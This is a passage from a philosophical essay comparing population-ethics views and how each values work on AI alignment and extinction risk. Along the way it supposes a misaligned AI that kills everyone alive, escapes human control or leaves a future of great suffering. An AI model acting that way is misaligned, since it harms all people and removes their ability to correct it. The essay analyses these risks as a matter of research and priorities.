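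The bottom row of the table comes from *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (Mogensen 2023). In that example, the outcome with 5 and 5 is better than the one with 6 and 1, but not better than having no second person. So the outcome with 6 and 1 is not better than having no second person either, even though the existing person gains and the new one has a good life.

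Suppose the existing person's 5 stands for a life cut short by extinction, and the 6 for a full life in a world that continues. The ranking does not favour survival, and a larger gain for the existing person would not change this. If survival gave the existing person 105 and the new person 1, an outcome with 5 and 200 would have a higher total but still would not be better than extinction, so survival would not be better than extinction either. Adding new good lives can therefore prevent the value of culture and knowledge, and even of saving everyone now alive, from making survival better than extinction.

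As a ranking of outcomes, the asymmetry may favour neither extinction nor survival. It clearly favours extinction only if the misery in future lives would outweigh everything good about survival, and it never clearly favours survival if survival would add even one good life. But hardly anyone who finds the asymmetry attractive would accept that saving 8.3 billion people is no improvement because some of them will have children.

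### Thomas's theory of uncertain choices

In *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, Thomas (2019) avoids this result by asking what we ought to choose instead of which outcome is better. On this theory, we ought to choose an option that benefits existing people and adds good lives. The theory also has to handle risk, since nobody knows in advance whose life will go badly.

On Thomas's view, we ought not to create people whose lives would be bad in expectation, and we may create people whose lives would be good in expectation, but we don't have to. A simpler rule, to minimize expected harm, would forbid creating any real child, because every child might have a bad life. Thomas imagines a possible child, Eve, who will have a well-being of 100 if a tossed coin lands on heads or tails, and −1 in the tiny chance that it lands on its edge. Creating Eve carries a minute expected harm and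 not creating her harms nobody, so the simpler rule forbids creating her.

This permission carries over to populations that are certain to include some misery. Suppose three possible people each have a two-thirds chance of a life at 10 and a one-third chance of a life at −1, and exactly one of them will get the bad life. Each has an expected well-being of about 6.3, so creating them seems permissible, even though the result is certain to be two happy people and one miserable one.

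Thomas generalizes the example with principles on which a choice depends only on each person's own prospects and on how many people would fare how well in each possible state of the world. If we also assume that multiplying the number of people at every level of welfare by the same factor makes no difference, these principles imply that a theory's verdicts about risk-free outcomes determine its verdicts about risky ones. The principles also provide a second answer to Holtug, because they allow good lives to justify creating some bad ones even though we are not required to create the good ones.

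Two questions remain open, and their answers give four versions of the theory. "Soft" versions let new good lives also justify making existing people worse off, while "hard" versions do not. "Wide" versions say that we ought to create a happier person instead of a different, less happy one, which is one response to the non-identity problem. "Narrow" versions deny that we ought to do so.

Thomas tests the versions on a choice between three policies. The status quo will very probably lead to a great future of 10²⁰ lives, all well worth living. It also carries a small risk of extinction and an equal risk of a drab future with just as many people, whose lives are barely worth living on average and in some cases miserable. One alternative replaces the possible extinction with a great future, and the other replaces the possible drab future with a great one. Both make present people worse off by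 the same amount.

| Version | Status quo or remove the extinction risk? | Permissible if all three policies are available |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow, soft | Either | Remove the extinction risk, or improve the drab future |
| Wide, soft | Either | Remove the extinction risk, or improve the drab future |
| Narrow, hard | Status quo | Improve the drab future |
| Wide, hard | Status quo | Improve the drab future |

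No version requires removing the extinction risk, and all four rule out the status quo. Thomas finds the second result surprising, particularly for the narrow, soft version, which is the most permissive. That result assumes that the expected misery in the drab future outweighs the burden on present people, which is likely when even a tiny fraction of 10²⁰ lives is an enormous number. The happy lives in the drab future can't justify the miserable ones here, because the great future has happy lives without the misery. Thomas tentatively rejects another way of setting up the narrow, hard version, in which the happy lives can justify the miserable ones and the status quo is the only permissible policy.

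The theory's recommendations can, uncomfortably, go round in a circle. Suppose option A has one person at 100, option B has the same person and two others all at 105, and option C has the first person at 95 and the two others at 125. Under the theory, we should choose B over A, and C over B. But it is at least permissible to choose A over C, since A is better for the one person who exists in every option. Thomas decides which options are permissible using a method from voting theory, where majority preferences can also go round in a circle.

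### Extinction compared with a future of suffering

A misaligned AI could end all sentient life or leave a future containing great suffering, and either outcome might begin with the AI killing everyone now alive. Under the asymmetry, we have no duty to create the happy lives that extinction would prevent, and the miserable lives it would prevent count in its favour. If suffering continues instead, each miserable life adds to the loss, without limit.

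Suppose that a future contained 10²⁰ lives, most of them drab and one in a million miserable, for a total of 10¹⁴ miserable lives. Even a one-in-10,000 chance of such a future amounts to 10 billion miserable lives in expectation, more than the number of people that certain extinction would kill today. A future of suffering can therefore matter more than extinction even if it is far less likely. The Center for Reducing Suffering compares preventing extinction to buying more tickets in a lottery where some outcomes are terrible, and reducing the risk of suffering to improving the average ticket.

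*Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017) treats such futures as comparable to extinction in both severity and probability. No data could establish how likely they are, but because the populations involved are so large, the worst cases could be a thousand times less likely than extinction and still outweigh it in expected value.

Negative utilitarianism leads to a similar priority from a more extreme premise. It holds that one outcome is worse than another if it contains more total suffering, however much happiness either contains. Under the asymmetry, a life is bad to add only if it isn't worth living as a whole, so adding a happy life with one toothache is neutral, whereas negative utilitarianism counts adding that life as bad because of the toothache. Greedy neutrality cannot offset this badness, because the theory only adds up suffering, and adding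 happy lives does not reduce the total.

In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart objected that a negative utilitarian should welcome a weapon that killed everyone instantly and painlessly, since everyone who lives on will suffer at least a little. Mogensen, following Knutsson, notes that this objection overlooks animals. If humans vanished and wildlife remained, total suffering might not fall, so the theory recommends the extinction of all beings that can suffer, but not necessarily of humans alone. Few philosophers now take negative utilitarianism seriously, and Karl Popper, whose remarks inspired it, later rejected that reading of them.

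Milder views, which give suffering more weight than happiness without ignoring happiness, have more supporters. Gloor (2018), in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, argues that people with such views should prioritize preventing the worst futures over preventing extinction, especially if survival leads to space colonization. Gloor also stresses cooperation with people who hold other values, which rules out trying to cause extinction.

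### Which AI would cause more suffering?

An AI that killed humanity would not necessarily end sentient life, because it might create digital minds of its own. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2014) compares a typical misaligned AI with one based on human values, using scores he describes as made up. The totals are the sums of his entries.

| Source of suffering | Misaligned AI | AI with human-inspired values |
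|---|---|---|
| Software components that can suffer | −20 | −30 |
| Experiments on digital minds | −80 | −60 |
| Extreme behaviour that humans would avoid | −10 | none |
| Simulations that people value for their own sake | none | −100 |
| Sadists with access to computing power | none | −15 |
| Wild nature, preserved or simulated | none | −3 |
| Creating more universe, if physics allows it | −100 | −70 |
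| New ways to reduce suffering | none | +50 |
| Total | −210 | −228 |

Human empathy lowers some of the scores in the right-hand column. An AI with human values might anaesthetize its experimental subjects, for example, while a misaligned one probably wouldn't care. But humans also want far more minds like their own. A factory that turns planets into paperclips may need little consciousness once it is running, while a civilization that enjoys rich simulated worlds might run vast numbers of them. Some could contain horrific experiences, as in Tomasik's example of violent video games with conscious monsters.

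The difference between the totals is far smaller than the uncertainty in the individual entries. Halving the score for valued simulations raises the human-inspired AI's total to −178, which is better than the misaligned AI's −210. If the misaligned AI wanted to minimize something, such as cancer, it might prefer a smaller universe, and changing that entry to Tomasik's +50 raises its total to −60. Tomasik attaches "huge error bars" to the comparison and leaves open which kind of AI would be worse.

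Other arguments both weaken and support the case for alignment on these views. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, aligning AI with human intentions seems neither sufficient nor necessary to prevent suffering on a vast scale. Leighton and Veldran (2026), in *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, warn that an AI aligned with present values could amplify their faults, or even make them permanent. For example, people who don't want to torture animals still pay for factory farms. The Center for Reducing Suffering fears that powerful AI could make animal suffering more intense, longer-lasting and harder to reverse. On the other hand, nobody can correct an AI that has escaped control, whereas people who control an AI can notice that something has gone wrong and stop it, and their descendants may come to care more about animals and digital minds.

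Tomasik also worries about near misses, in which designers get an AI's values almost right. An AI with random goals has little reason to create anything like a human being. An AI with nearly the right values might fill computers with simulated people, but simulate them crudely to save resources and so leave them mentally ill or terrified, with nobody able to switch it off. On this account, the risk of suffering is low when alignment fails completely, rises as researchers get closer to success, and falls again once humans can reliably correct mistakes. The argument assumes that a poor copy of human values is worse than none, which is plausible for some failures, but there is no evidence that it is true in general.

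If near misses are the main danger, a donor might fund research into making failures less harmful, as Tomasik suggests, alongside research into preventing them. Gloor thinks alignment work is probably good from a suffering-focused view, and better with such precautions. That seems reasonable, but the arguments leave it unclear whether alignment work would reduce suffering or increase it.

### When the deaths of existing people settle the matter

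Thomas's test case leaves out the people whom a catastrophe would kill, since removing the extinction risk in that case only costs present people something. Adding their deaths back changes the result. For a catastrophe that ends all sentient life, let *D* be the well-being that existing people would lose, *H* the total happiness in future good lives, and *M* the total misery in future bad ones. If prevention costs little, Thomas's formulas give these verdicts:

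| Future misery | Narrow, soft version | The other three versions |
|---|---|---|
| *M* is less than *D* | Prevent the catastrophe | Prevent the catastrophe |
| *M* is between *D* and *D* + *H* | Either is permissible | Prevent the catastrophe |
| *M* is more than *D* + *H* | Do not prevent it | Do not prevent it |

On three of the four versions, then, anyone who expects future happiness to exceed future misery ought to prevent extinction, because the happy lives offset the miserable ones and the deaths of existing people are a further reason to prevent it. On the narrow, soft version, we ought to prevent extinction only if those deaths outweigh all future misery by themselves. Existing people would lose about 270 billion years of life. If a year of misery is as bad as an ordinary year is good, about 4 billion miserable lives of 70 years would match that loss. In a future of 10¹⁶ people,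 this is one life in 2.6 million, so for a large future this version will usually permit either preventing extinction or allowing it.

None of the versions makes the reason to prevent extinction stronger than *D*, because happy future lives can remove an objection to survival but can't add to the case for it. Someone who accepts the asymmetry therefore has at most a presentist's reason to pay for preventing extinction, and the comparison with bed nets is no more favorable to alignment than before. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres 2025) uses the term "equivalence views" for positions on which extinction is exactly as bad as the way it happens. These versions come close to that when future happiness outweighs future misery.

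Deaths are less decisive when the alternative to an aligned AI is a misaligned one that creates new minds. Both soft versions always permit whatever maximizes expected total well-being, so they never forbid alignment work to someone who expects an aligned future to contain more well-being overall, even if it also contains more misery. Holtug's simpler arithmetic, which weighs only deaths and misery, gives a far less stable verdict. Suppose the two futures differ in misery by a thousand times *D*, but we don't know which has more. Even with the deaths counted, the arithmetic then favors alignment only if we put the chance that the aligned future has more misery below 50.05%, and nobody can estimate it that precisely. A negative utilitarian would count the suffering involved in dying and any grief among survivors, but not the deaths themselves.

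## Average and variable-value views

Under average utilitarianism, unlike under the procreation asymmetry, extra happy lives can be an improvement, but only if they raise the average well-being of everyone who ever lives. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas 2024) begins with a case in which this condition seems to defeat the argument from the size of the future.

Suppose 10 billion people exist, each with a lifetime well-being of 1. We can either raise all of them to 2, or leave them as they are and create *n* new people at 1.5. A totalist prefers to create the new people if there are more than 6.7 billion of them. An average utilitarian never does, because the first option gives an average of 2 and the second always gives less than 1.5. If the new people are the generations that an AI catastrophe would prevent, no number of them is worth as much on the average view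 as doubling the well-being of people alive today.

### Everyone else who ever lives

Those averages leave out animals and the dead. Hurka's *Average Utilitarianisms* (1982) discusses theories that average happiness across everyone in human history. Tarsney and Thomas include every being with well-being, including past animals and any aliens. They use "background population" to mean the beings whose numbers and well-being our choices don't affect.

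If we add a background of 10¹⁵ beings with a well-being of 0, either option changes the overall average only slightly, and creating the new people is the better option once *n* exceeds about 6.67 billion. That threshold is only about 89,000 people higher than a totalist would require. The table shows how the answer changes with the background.

| Background population | New people needed to beat raising everyone to 2 |
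|---|---|
| None | No number is enough |
| 10¹¹ at 0 | 7.6 billion |
| 10¹⁵ at −1 | 4 billion |
| 10¹⁵ at 0 | 6.67 billion |
| 10¹⁵ at 1 | 20 billion |
| 10¹⁵ at 1.5 or higher | No number is enough |

The pattern follows from a simple formula. Let the background have *Z* members with an average well-being of *c*, and let an option contain *N* other people. Then

*overall average = c + S ÷ (N + Z)*

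where *S* is the sum of the amounts by which those *N* people are above or below *c*. This sum is exactly what a critical-level view calculates if its critical level is *c*. When *Z* is far larger than *N*, every option has nearly the same denominator, so the option with the largest *S* has the highest average.

Tarsney and Thomas's theorem makes this precise. If a critical-level view with level *c* prefers option A to option B, average utilitarianism agrees whenever

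*Z > (N_A × S_B − N_B × S_A) ÷ (S_A − S_B)*

With 10 billion new people in the example, any background population of more than 30 billion people with well-being 0 is large enough. As the background population grows, average utilitarianism converges to a critical-level view, with the background's average well-being as the critical level.

### The views of Hurka and Ng

A second theorem extends the result to variable-value views, which Hurka introduced in *Value and population size* (1983). Ng developed a similar theory, "number-dampened total utility", in *What Should We Do About Future Generations?* (1989), although he thought impartial comparisons should use the plain total. Once the background is very large, the multiplier these theories apply to average well-being has almost reached its limit, so only changes in the average still matter.

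The theorem doesn't specify how large the background must be, because the multiplier can rise as slowly as we like. But the version in the table of rival views, which multiplied the average by 100*n*/(100 + *n*), ranks outcomes exactly as average utilitarianism would if there were 100 additional beings at welfare level 0.

The constant of 100 was only for illustration, and a believable version needs a much larger one. If 100 billion people have lived, with an average well-being of 1, the constant must be at least 900 billion for adding someone at 0.1 not to make the world worse. With that constant, and with no animals or aliens in the background population, adding 10¹⁷ future people at 2 is worth about 190 times as much as doubling the well-being of everyone alive today. Spears and Stefánsson (2024), in *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests*, applied this kind of test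 to two leading variable-value views and found that realistic assumptions make them nearly totalist.

### What a catastrophe costs on the average view

About 10¹¹ humans have ever lived. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out 66 million years ago, assuming that 10¹¹ wild mammals have been alive at any time and that a tenth of them die each year. The same method gives 5 × 10²⁰ vertebrates over the past 500 million years. By comparison, if Earth supported 10 billion people at a time for another billion years, and each lived for a century, there would be 10¹⁷ future people.

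A civilization that settled space could be far larger, with perhaps 10⁵² digital lives. But the whole universe is at least 150 times the size of the part we could ever reach. If such civilizations are common, nearly all of them are beyond our influence and so belong to the background population.

Tarsney and Thomas then ask how much well-being present people should give up to reduce the risk of a catastrophe, which they define as anything that drastically reduces the future population. They assume 10¹⁰ present people at well-being level 1, 10¹⁷ future people at level 2 if there is no catastrophe, a background average of 0 and a 50% risk of catastrophe. Their exchange rate is the loss in present people's average well-being that a small cut in risk would justify, divided by the size of the cut. The last column converts this rate into percentage points.

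| View | Background | Exchange rate | Cut in risk that justifies a 1% loss for everyone alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | None | 2 | 0.5 points |
| Average | 10¹³ | 4,001 | 0.00025 points |
| Average | 10²⁰ | 19.99 million | 0.00000005 points |
| Critical level of 0 | Any size | 20 million | 0.00000005 points |

The last row also gives the exchange rate under totalism, since critical-level utilitarianism with a critical level of 0 is the same view. Average utilitarianism gives almost the same rate with a background of 10²⁰. With a background of 10¹³, its rate is far lower but still 2,000 times what it would be with no background.

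The 50% risk is much higher than most researchers' estimates. At 5%, the exchange rate for a background of 10¹³ rises to about 40,000. If humanity survives, people alive today will be only one in 10 million of all those who live from now on, so making them better off changes the average noticeably only if the catastrophe happens, which is ten times less likely at 5% than at 50%.

If $1 billion spent on bed nets saves 200,000 people, and each gains a whole lifetime at 1, the average well-being of the 10 billion people alive rises by 0.00002. At a 5% risk and with a background of 10¹³, alignment work matches this if $1 billion lowers the risk by one in 2 billion. With no background, it has to lower the risk by one in a million. Lewis's hypothetical project lowers the risk by one in a million, which fell well short of the presentist's threshold of one in 41,500. Here, the project is 2,000 times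 as effective as the nets with the background and equally effective without it. Counting the deaths of people now alive, which these figures leave out, would strengthen the case for alignment.

### The rule for handling risk

These calculations assume that average utilitarians should maximize expected average well-being. Tarsney and Thomas treat this rule as a natural default, but Gustafsson and Spears (2023) show in *Ex-Post Average Utilitarianism Can Be Worse for All Affected* that it can go against the interests of everyone a choice affects.

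For example, suppose the population is equally likely to end up large or small. A policy would make one person better off by 1 if the population is large and worse off by 0.5 if it is small, and would affect nobody else. The policy is good for this person on balance, but the rule can still reject it because one person's loss changes the average more in a small population.

*Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism* raises an odder problem. With a background population of 10¹³, giving a thousand strangers one extra unit of well-being each raises the average by about 10⁻¹⁰. If you are the only being in the world, giving yourself one unit raises the average by 1. Even a one-in-a-billion chance that you are alone therefore makes helping yourself worth ten times as much as helping the strangers. A large background population can't solve this, because there isn't one if you are alone.

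Tarsney and Thomas mention an alternative rule that divides expected total well-being by the expected number of beings. It gives sensible answers in both examples. With a 5% risk and a background of 10¹³, it reduces the exchange rate from 40,000 to about 2,100, so $1 billion of alignment work must lower the risk by about one in 100 million to match the nets. Lewis's project would still beat them by a factor of 100. With no background, the risk must fall by about one in 50,000 under this rule, which is close to the presentist's threshold. The choice of rule therefore matters less than whether the background counts.

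### Should people we can't affect matter?

It seems absurd that the value of saving humanity should depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, a problem philosophers call the Egyptology objection. One proposed solution is to average well-being within each generation and then add up the averages. On this view, extinction is extremely bad even without a background population, since a billion years would contain more than 30 million generations, each of which could add about as much value as ours. But Tarsney, Geruso and Spears argue in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* that this view avoids only the most literal form of the objection, because the value of adding a person still depends on irrelevant lives, such as those of strangers born in the same generation.

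An average utilitarian could instead count only those whom present choices might affect, leaving out everyone in the past or in unreachable parts of the universe. Tarsney and Thomas reply that it seems hard to justify an act that improves our own future but makes the world as a whole worse.

They also show that people who share this restricted view can work against each other. Suppose Ann must create one person, who will either have a well-being of 0 and die before Ben chooses, or have a well-being of −1 and live past his choice. Ben then creates either three people at 5 or one person at 6. If Ann creates the person at 0, Ben ignores that person and creates the one at 6, for an average of 3 from Ann's point of view. If she creates the person at −1, Ben must include that life in his average, so he does better by creating the three people at 5, for an average of 3.5. Ann therefore creates the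 person at −1, although both would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three at 5.

Their last reply is that the future also contains a background population, because most choices will barely change the number or well-being of wild animals over the next century, including at least 10¹² mammals. This is plausible for a choice about bed nets, but it fails for an AI catastrophe that ends all life, since those animals would then never be born. In that case, someone who averages only over present and future beings gets roughly the exchange rate in the first row of the table. Alignment may still compete with bed nets, but the size of the future does little to increase its importance.

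### Should animals count fully?

Most of the known background consists of small animals, and some philosophers would give them less weight than humans. Shelly Kagan suggests that a mouse might count for a fiftieth of a person. If every past mammal counted for that little, all 6.6 × 10¹⁷ of them would be equivalent to about 10¹⁶ people. Humans have nearly 3,000 times as many cortical neurons as mice, and weighting past mammals by lifespan and number of cortical neurons lowers the figure to the 10¹³ in the table.

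Leaving animals out entirely makes a bigger difference, but past humans still outnumber the living by more than ten to one. If past humans had an average well-being of 1, the exchange rate at a 5% risk is about 220, compared with 20 with no background population and 40,000 with a background population of 10¹³. The case for alignment on the average view is therefore fairly robust to doubts about animals, but much less robust to excluding everyone in the past.

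### Why average well-being decides

If a background population of 10¹³ has well-being 0 and 10¹⁷ future people have well-being 2, the overall average is almost exactly 2. If only 10¹⁵ future people ever live, the average is still 1.98. Losing 99% of the future population therefore lowers the average by only about 1%, while halving everyone's well-being halves it. An AI catastrophe that confined humanity to a small but happy future would be a minor loss on the average view but an enormous one on the total view.

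If the background is much larger than the future, the number of future people matters again, but the background's average well-being still determines whether survival is good or bad. Suppose advanced alien civilizations dominate the background and have an average well-being of 3. Each future human with a well-being of 2 then lowers the overall average, so preventing human extinction makes the world worse. A larger future increases this harm, just as it would increase the benefit if future humans were above the average. Tarsney and Thomas think the background average is probably close to zero, and perhaps slightly negative, if the background consists mostly of small animals, but could be almost anything if it consists mostly of advanced aliens.

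Mogensen examines what follows if average welfare is negative. Average and variable-value views then behave like a critical-level view with a negative level, so human survival could be an improvement even if most future lives weren't worth living. Parfit illustrated the general problem with a world in which tyrants torture almost everyone. If people there have children who will suffer slightly less than they do, average utilitarianism counts this as an improvement, a conclusion most population ethicists find absurd.

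Other people seem less sure. Mogensen and colleagues found that participants comparing specific populations tended to favour adding miserable people if this raised average welfare. When asked about this in general terms, they disapproved only mildly, with a mean rating of 3.31 on a 1-to-7 scale where 4 was neutral.

Past life on Earth may be a poor guide to how well life elsewhere fares. Mogensen points out that distant planets may already have gone through stages that lie in Earth's future, which human descendants could dominate. But the observable universe contains roughly 10²⁰ Earth-like planets, most of them older than Earth, and nobody has found signs of life on any of them. One possible explanation is that animals are common but technological civilizations are rare. If so, most of the background population elsewhere would be wild animals too, which would make a high average unlikely.

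A large background population also revives problems that these views were meant to avoid. Totalism implies that a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better than any given population of excellent lives, which Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. When average welfare in the background population is 0, average utilitarianism implies that adding enough barely good lives is better than adding a smaller number of excellent ones. When the background average is 1, adding 50 people with welfare 0.5 is worse than adding ten with welfare −1. Tarsney and Thomas find these results nearly as counterintuitive as the original problems, but don't think the results refute the views.

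### Critical levels and extinction

A critical-level view adopted in its own right doesn't depend on distant beings in this way, because its critical level is fixed. If 10¹⁷ future people would live at welfare level 2 and the critical level is 1, the loss from extinction is half what it is under totalism, but still astronomical. If the critical level is above 2, extinction is an astronomical gain.

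Animals make the verdict harder to accept. Mogensen argues that a critical level high enough to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion is probably higher than the well-being of most animals, even those whose lives are worth living. If so, each of those lives makes the world worse, and human civilization improves it by destroying wildlife. Some defenders set a lower critical level for animals with little sense of their own past and future. But if the level for ants is zero, a large enough population of barely happy ants is better than any human population, and the Repugnant Conclusion returns.

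### If AI systems have well-being

Large numbers of AI systems with well-being could change all of these verdicts. Suppose that 10¹⁷ future humans have well-being of 2 and 10¹⁹ AI systems have well-being of 0.1, with a background population of 10¹³ at 0. The AI systems lower the average from 2 to about 0.12. On the average view, creating them removes 94% of the value that human survival would have added, even though every one of them has a life worth living. A totalist would value this future six times as highly as the one with humans alone. If the background population were 10²⁰ at 0 instead, the average utilitarian would also prefer to include the AI systems.

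In either case, the well-being of the AI systems matters more than the number of humans. Raising each system from 0.1 to 0.2 adds five times the total well-being of all the humans. The same arithmetic would apply if AI systems replaced humanity. Alignment is therefore valuable to an average utilitarian partly because of how humans who keep control would treat the AI systems they create.

The result also depends on how we count AI systems. Mogensen discusses economist Robin Hanson's scenario of a future in which copies of human minds run on computers, and copies that exist for only minutes or hours do most of the work. If each copy is a separate life, its lifetime well-being is tiny and almost certainly below any plausible positive critical level. On a critical-level view, Hanson's prosperous economy would then be a moral catastrophe. The same would be true on the average view, unless the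 background average were about zero or lower. If we instead weight lives by their length, as Tarsney and Thomas consider doing for animals, a copy that runs for an hour counts for about a millionth of a human life, and a life that goes well no longer counts as bad just because it is short.

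## Satisficing, bounded value and aversion to risk

Average and variable-value views disagree with totalism about what makes an outcome good, but a critic can also accept the totalist's account and object to how Bostrom uses it. Satisficing limits what we are obliged to do. Bounded value limits how good or bad any outcome can be. Aversion to risk gives bad possibilities more weight than their probabilities alone would. People often group these ideas together as reasons to distrust arguments about enormous futures, but the ideas can lead to opposite conclusions about alignment.

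### When good enough is enough

In 1984 the philosopher Michael Slote argued that an act can be right if its consequences are merely good enough. Satisficing doesn't specify where that threshold lies, so it doesn't settle whether a 5% chance that everyone dies is acceptable. A satisficer who is content with 90% of the best attainable expected value could accept the risk, since it reduces that value by only a twentieth. But with 8.3 billion people alive, a 5% risk means 415 million expected deaths. Hardly anyone would call a policy good enough if it were certain to kill 415 million people and a cheap alternative existed, so a satisficer who tolerates the 5% risk has to explain why chance makes it acceptable.

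In 2006, Ben Bradley raised the more general objection that satisficing seems to permit people to make outcomes worse for no reason. Suppose the world is on course for an outcome worth 100, and 90 is good enough. Someone could then step in and bring the outcome down to 90. An engineer would be allowed to switch off a working safeguard, provided the extra danger left the world above the threshold. Bradley argued that every version of satisficing he could formulate has this flaw, including versions that appeal to the agent's personal sacrifice. It seems sensible for a satisficer to add a separate rule against causing harm, but that rule might forbid a company to build dangerous AI.

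Satisficing also does little to help a donor choose between alignment and bed nets. It appeals mainly because it spares people endless sacrifice, but a donor who has decided to give $5,000 makes the same sacrifice either way. Satisficing is most useful as an objection to the claim that we must keep making sacrifices as long as any risk remains.

### A ceiling on value

Variable-value views limit how much extra people can add. A bounded view caps the value of everything together, much as the "full cup" view does for a single lifespan. One simple version, with a ceiling of 100 billion lives, is

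*value = 100 billion × (1 − e^(−n ÷ 100 billion))*

where *n* is the number of good lives at stake. The 8.3 billion people alive today count almost in full, as 8 billion. A hundred billion lives count as 63 billion, and 10¹⁷ lives count as 100 billion.

Suppose that extinction would prevent 10¹⁷ lives, and that $1 billion could go to one of two alignment programmes or to nets.

| Use of $1 billion | Lives, without a ceiling | Lives, with the ceiling |
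|---|---|---|
| Cut the risk by one in a billion | 100 million | 100 |
| Cut the risk by one in a hundred | 10¹⁵ | 1 billion |
| Buy bed nets | 200,000 | 200,000 |

Without a ceiling, both programmes beat the nets. With the ceiling, the nets beat the first programme by a factor of 2,000, but the second programme still beats the nets by a factor of 5,000. A project breaks even if it lowers the risk by two in a million (0.0002 percentage points), a twelfth of the reduction a presentist requires. Lewis's hypothetical project lowers the risk by one in a million, so it falls short by only half.

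The ceiling of 100 billion is arbitrary. With a ceiling of 10 billion, the break-even is close to the presentist's, and a high enough ceiling leads to the totalist's conclusion. Bounded value therefore covers a range of views, and a donor who adopts one has to decide how many lives it takes to reach the ceiling.

The result also depends on what the ceiling covers. If it covers the whole of history and humanity survives to fill the galaxy, total value will reach the ceiling whatever we do now, so saving a child from malaria adds almost nothing. The nets would then matter mainly if a catastrophe came soon, so at a 5% risk of one they would be worth about a twentieth as much. That would favour alignment for a bad reason, since a child's life isn't worth less because distant descendants will flourish. The table applies the ceiling only to what a single choice puts at stake, which avoids this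 problem but lets someone get round the ceiling by dividing one large choice into many small ones.

Any ceiling also makes people extremely cautious once a future is large enough. With the function above, a certain future of 10¹² good lives is better than a future of 10¹⁷ that carries a one-in-10,000 risk of extinction. If the same ceiling applies to misery, it also limits how much bad outcomes count. In the earlier discussion of the procreation asymmetry, a one-in-10,000 chance of a future with 10¹⁴ miserable lives came to 10 billion such lives in expectation. With the ceiling, it comes to 10 million.

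### Minute chances of vast payoffs

Bounded value is most useful against arguments that multiply a tiny probability by a huge payoff. In *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, Tarsney (2023) examined how far the case for shaping the distant future depends on such arguments. He compared two ways to spend $1 million. Vitamin A supplements would save about 333 lives, or 10,000 years of healthy life. Work on existential risk would raise the probability that an intelligent civilization exists in 1,000 years.

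Tarsney deliberately chose assumptions unfavourable to the second option. He supposed that humanity would raise its chances of survival by only one percentage point if it devoted all its labour to that goal for 1,000 years. A million dollars buys a minute share of that labour, so it raises the chances by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. The benefit also fades over time, because in any later year a catastrophe might destroy the civilization, or another intelligent species might have replaced it anyway if it had died out.

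If humanity spreads to other stars at a tenth of the speed of light, the work on existential risk does more good than the supplements as long as the annual chance of such an event is below about one in 7,400. If humanity never leaves the solar system, the chance has to be below about one in 80 million, and a chance that low is very hard to believe.

Uncertainty reverses this comparison. Suppose we give a one-in-1,000 chance to interstellar settlement. If settlement happens, we give a one-in-1,000 chance to a civilization so stable that such events occur at most once in a million years, and a one-in-a-million chance to computers around each star that support the equivalent of 10²⁵ happy human lives at a time. The work on existential risk now does at least 150 billion times as much good in expectation as the supplements. But nearly all of this advantage comes from a combination of assumptions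 with a probability of one in a trillion. The probability that this combination holds and the $1 million makes the difference is 2 × 10⁻²⁶.

Tarsney concluded that the long-term case looks robust for anyone willing to maximize expected value with such tiny probabilities, but that on some plausible empirical assumptions it depends heavily on those probabilities. Where it does, the case fails under the ceiling of 100 billion lives, because a probability of 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ is then worth at most 0.002 lives, compared with 333 for the supplements.

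The comparison reverses under the same ceiling if the money reduces extinction risk by more. Tarsney mentions an estimate by Benjamin Todd that $100 billion could lower the risk by one percentage point. At that rate, $1 million lowers it by one in 10 million, which is worth 10,000 lives under the ceiling, about 30 times as many as the supplements save. This result requires only that the risk is at least one percentage point and that money can remove that point, not that people settle other galaxies or create simulated minds. A presentist has to establish the same two things.

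One in 10 million is still a small probability, and some people would rather ignore very small probabilities than put a ceiling on value. But suppose 100,000 donors could each give $1 million to Todd's programme. If each ignored any chance below one in a million, none would give, although together they could reduce the risk by one percentage point. Such a rule makes sense only if it applies to the programme as a whole.

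### How much survival is worth if other dangers remain

An AI catastrophe costs less, even for a totalist, if something else would probably have destroyed humanity soon afterward. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, works this out with a simple model. Each century of human existence has a value *v*, and each carries the same risk of extinction *r*. The expected value lost if humanity dies out in this century is then

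*loss = v ÷ r*

In Thorstad's model, at a risk of 20% per century, which is close to Ord's estimate for this century, the loss is only five centuries' worth of value. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth (from 20% to 18%, for example) is worth a tenth of a century's value, whether the risk starts at 20% or 2%. A high risk in every century therefore makes each percentage point removed from this century's risk less valuable, although people who believe that existential risk is high often take this as a reason to spend more on reducing it.

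The exception is what he calls the time of perils, a dangerous period after which the risk falls to a very low level. The table adapts his results to compare a totalist with a presentist. It assumes that 10 billion people are alive at any time, so a century contains 10¹² years of life. A presentist values a one-percentage-point cut in risk at about 2.7 billion years of life.

| Extinction risk | Value to a totalist of one percentage point less risk this century | Multiple of the presentist's value |
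|---|---|---|
| 20% in every century | 50 billion years | 19 |
| 20% for 20 centuries, then 0.01% | 1.5 trillion years | 550 |
| 20% for two centuries, then 1% | 0.8 trillion years | 300 |
| 20% for two centuries, then 0.1% | 8 trillion years | 3,000 |
| 20% for two centuries, then 0.01% | 80 trillion years | 30,000 |

In the first row, giving up totalism makes alignment 19 times less valuable, a much smaller difference than the 4,000-fold disagreement about the cost of reducing the risk. If the value of a century grew with the square of time, perhaps because humanity was spreading through space, the multiple in the first row would rise to about 830, still far below the figures in Bostrom's 2003 paper.

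*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) applies the same reasoning to published estimates. Bostrom argued that if Earth could support 10¹⁶ future lives over a billion years, lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives. But for humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting a billion years, the risk in each century must be below about two in a million, and one generation can't keep it that low for all the generations after it.

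Thorstad also recalculated estimates of the cost of preventing biological catastrophes, one of which was $50 per year of life. Adding a 20% risk per century from all sources raised it to $20,000, and also assuming that the spending reduces risk only in this century raised it to $100,000. With a total risk of 1% per century instead of 20%, the last figure would be $5,000.

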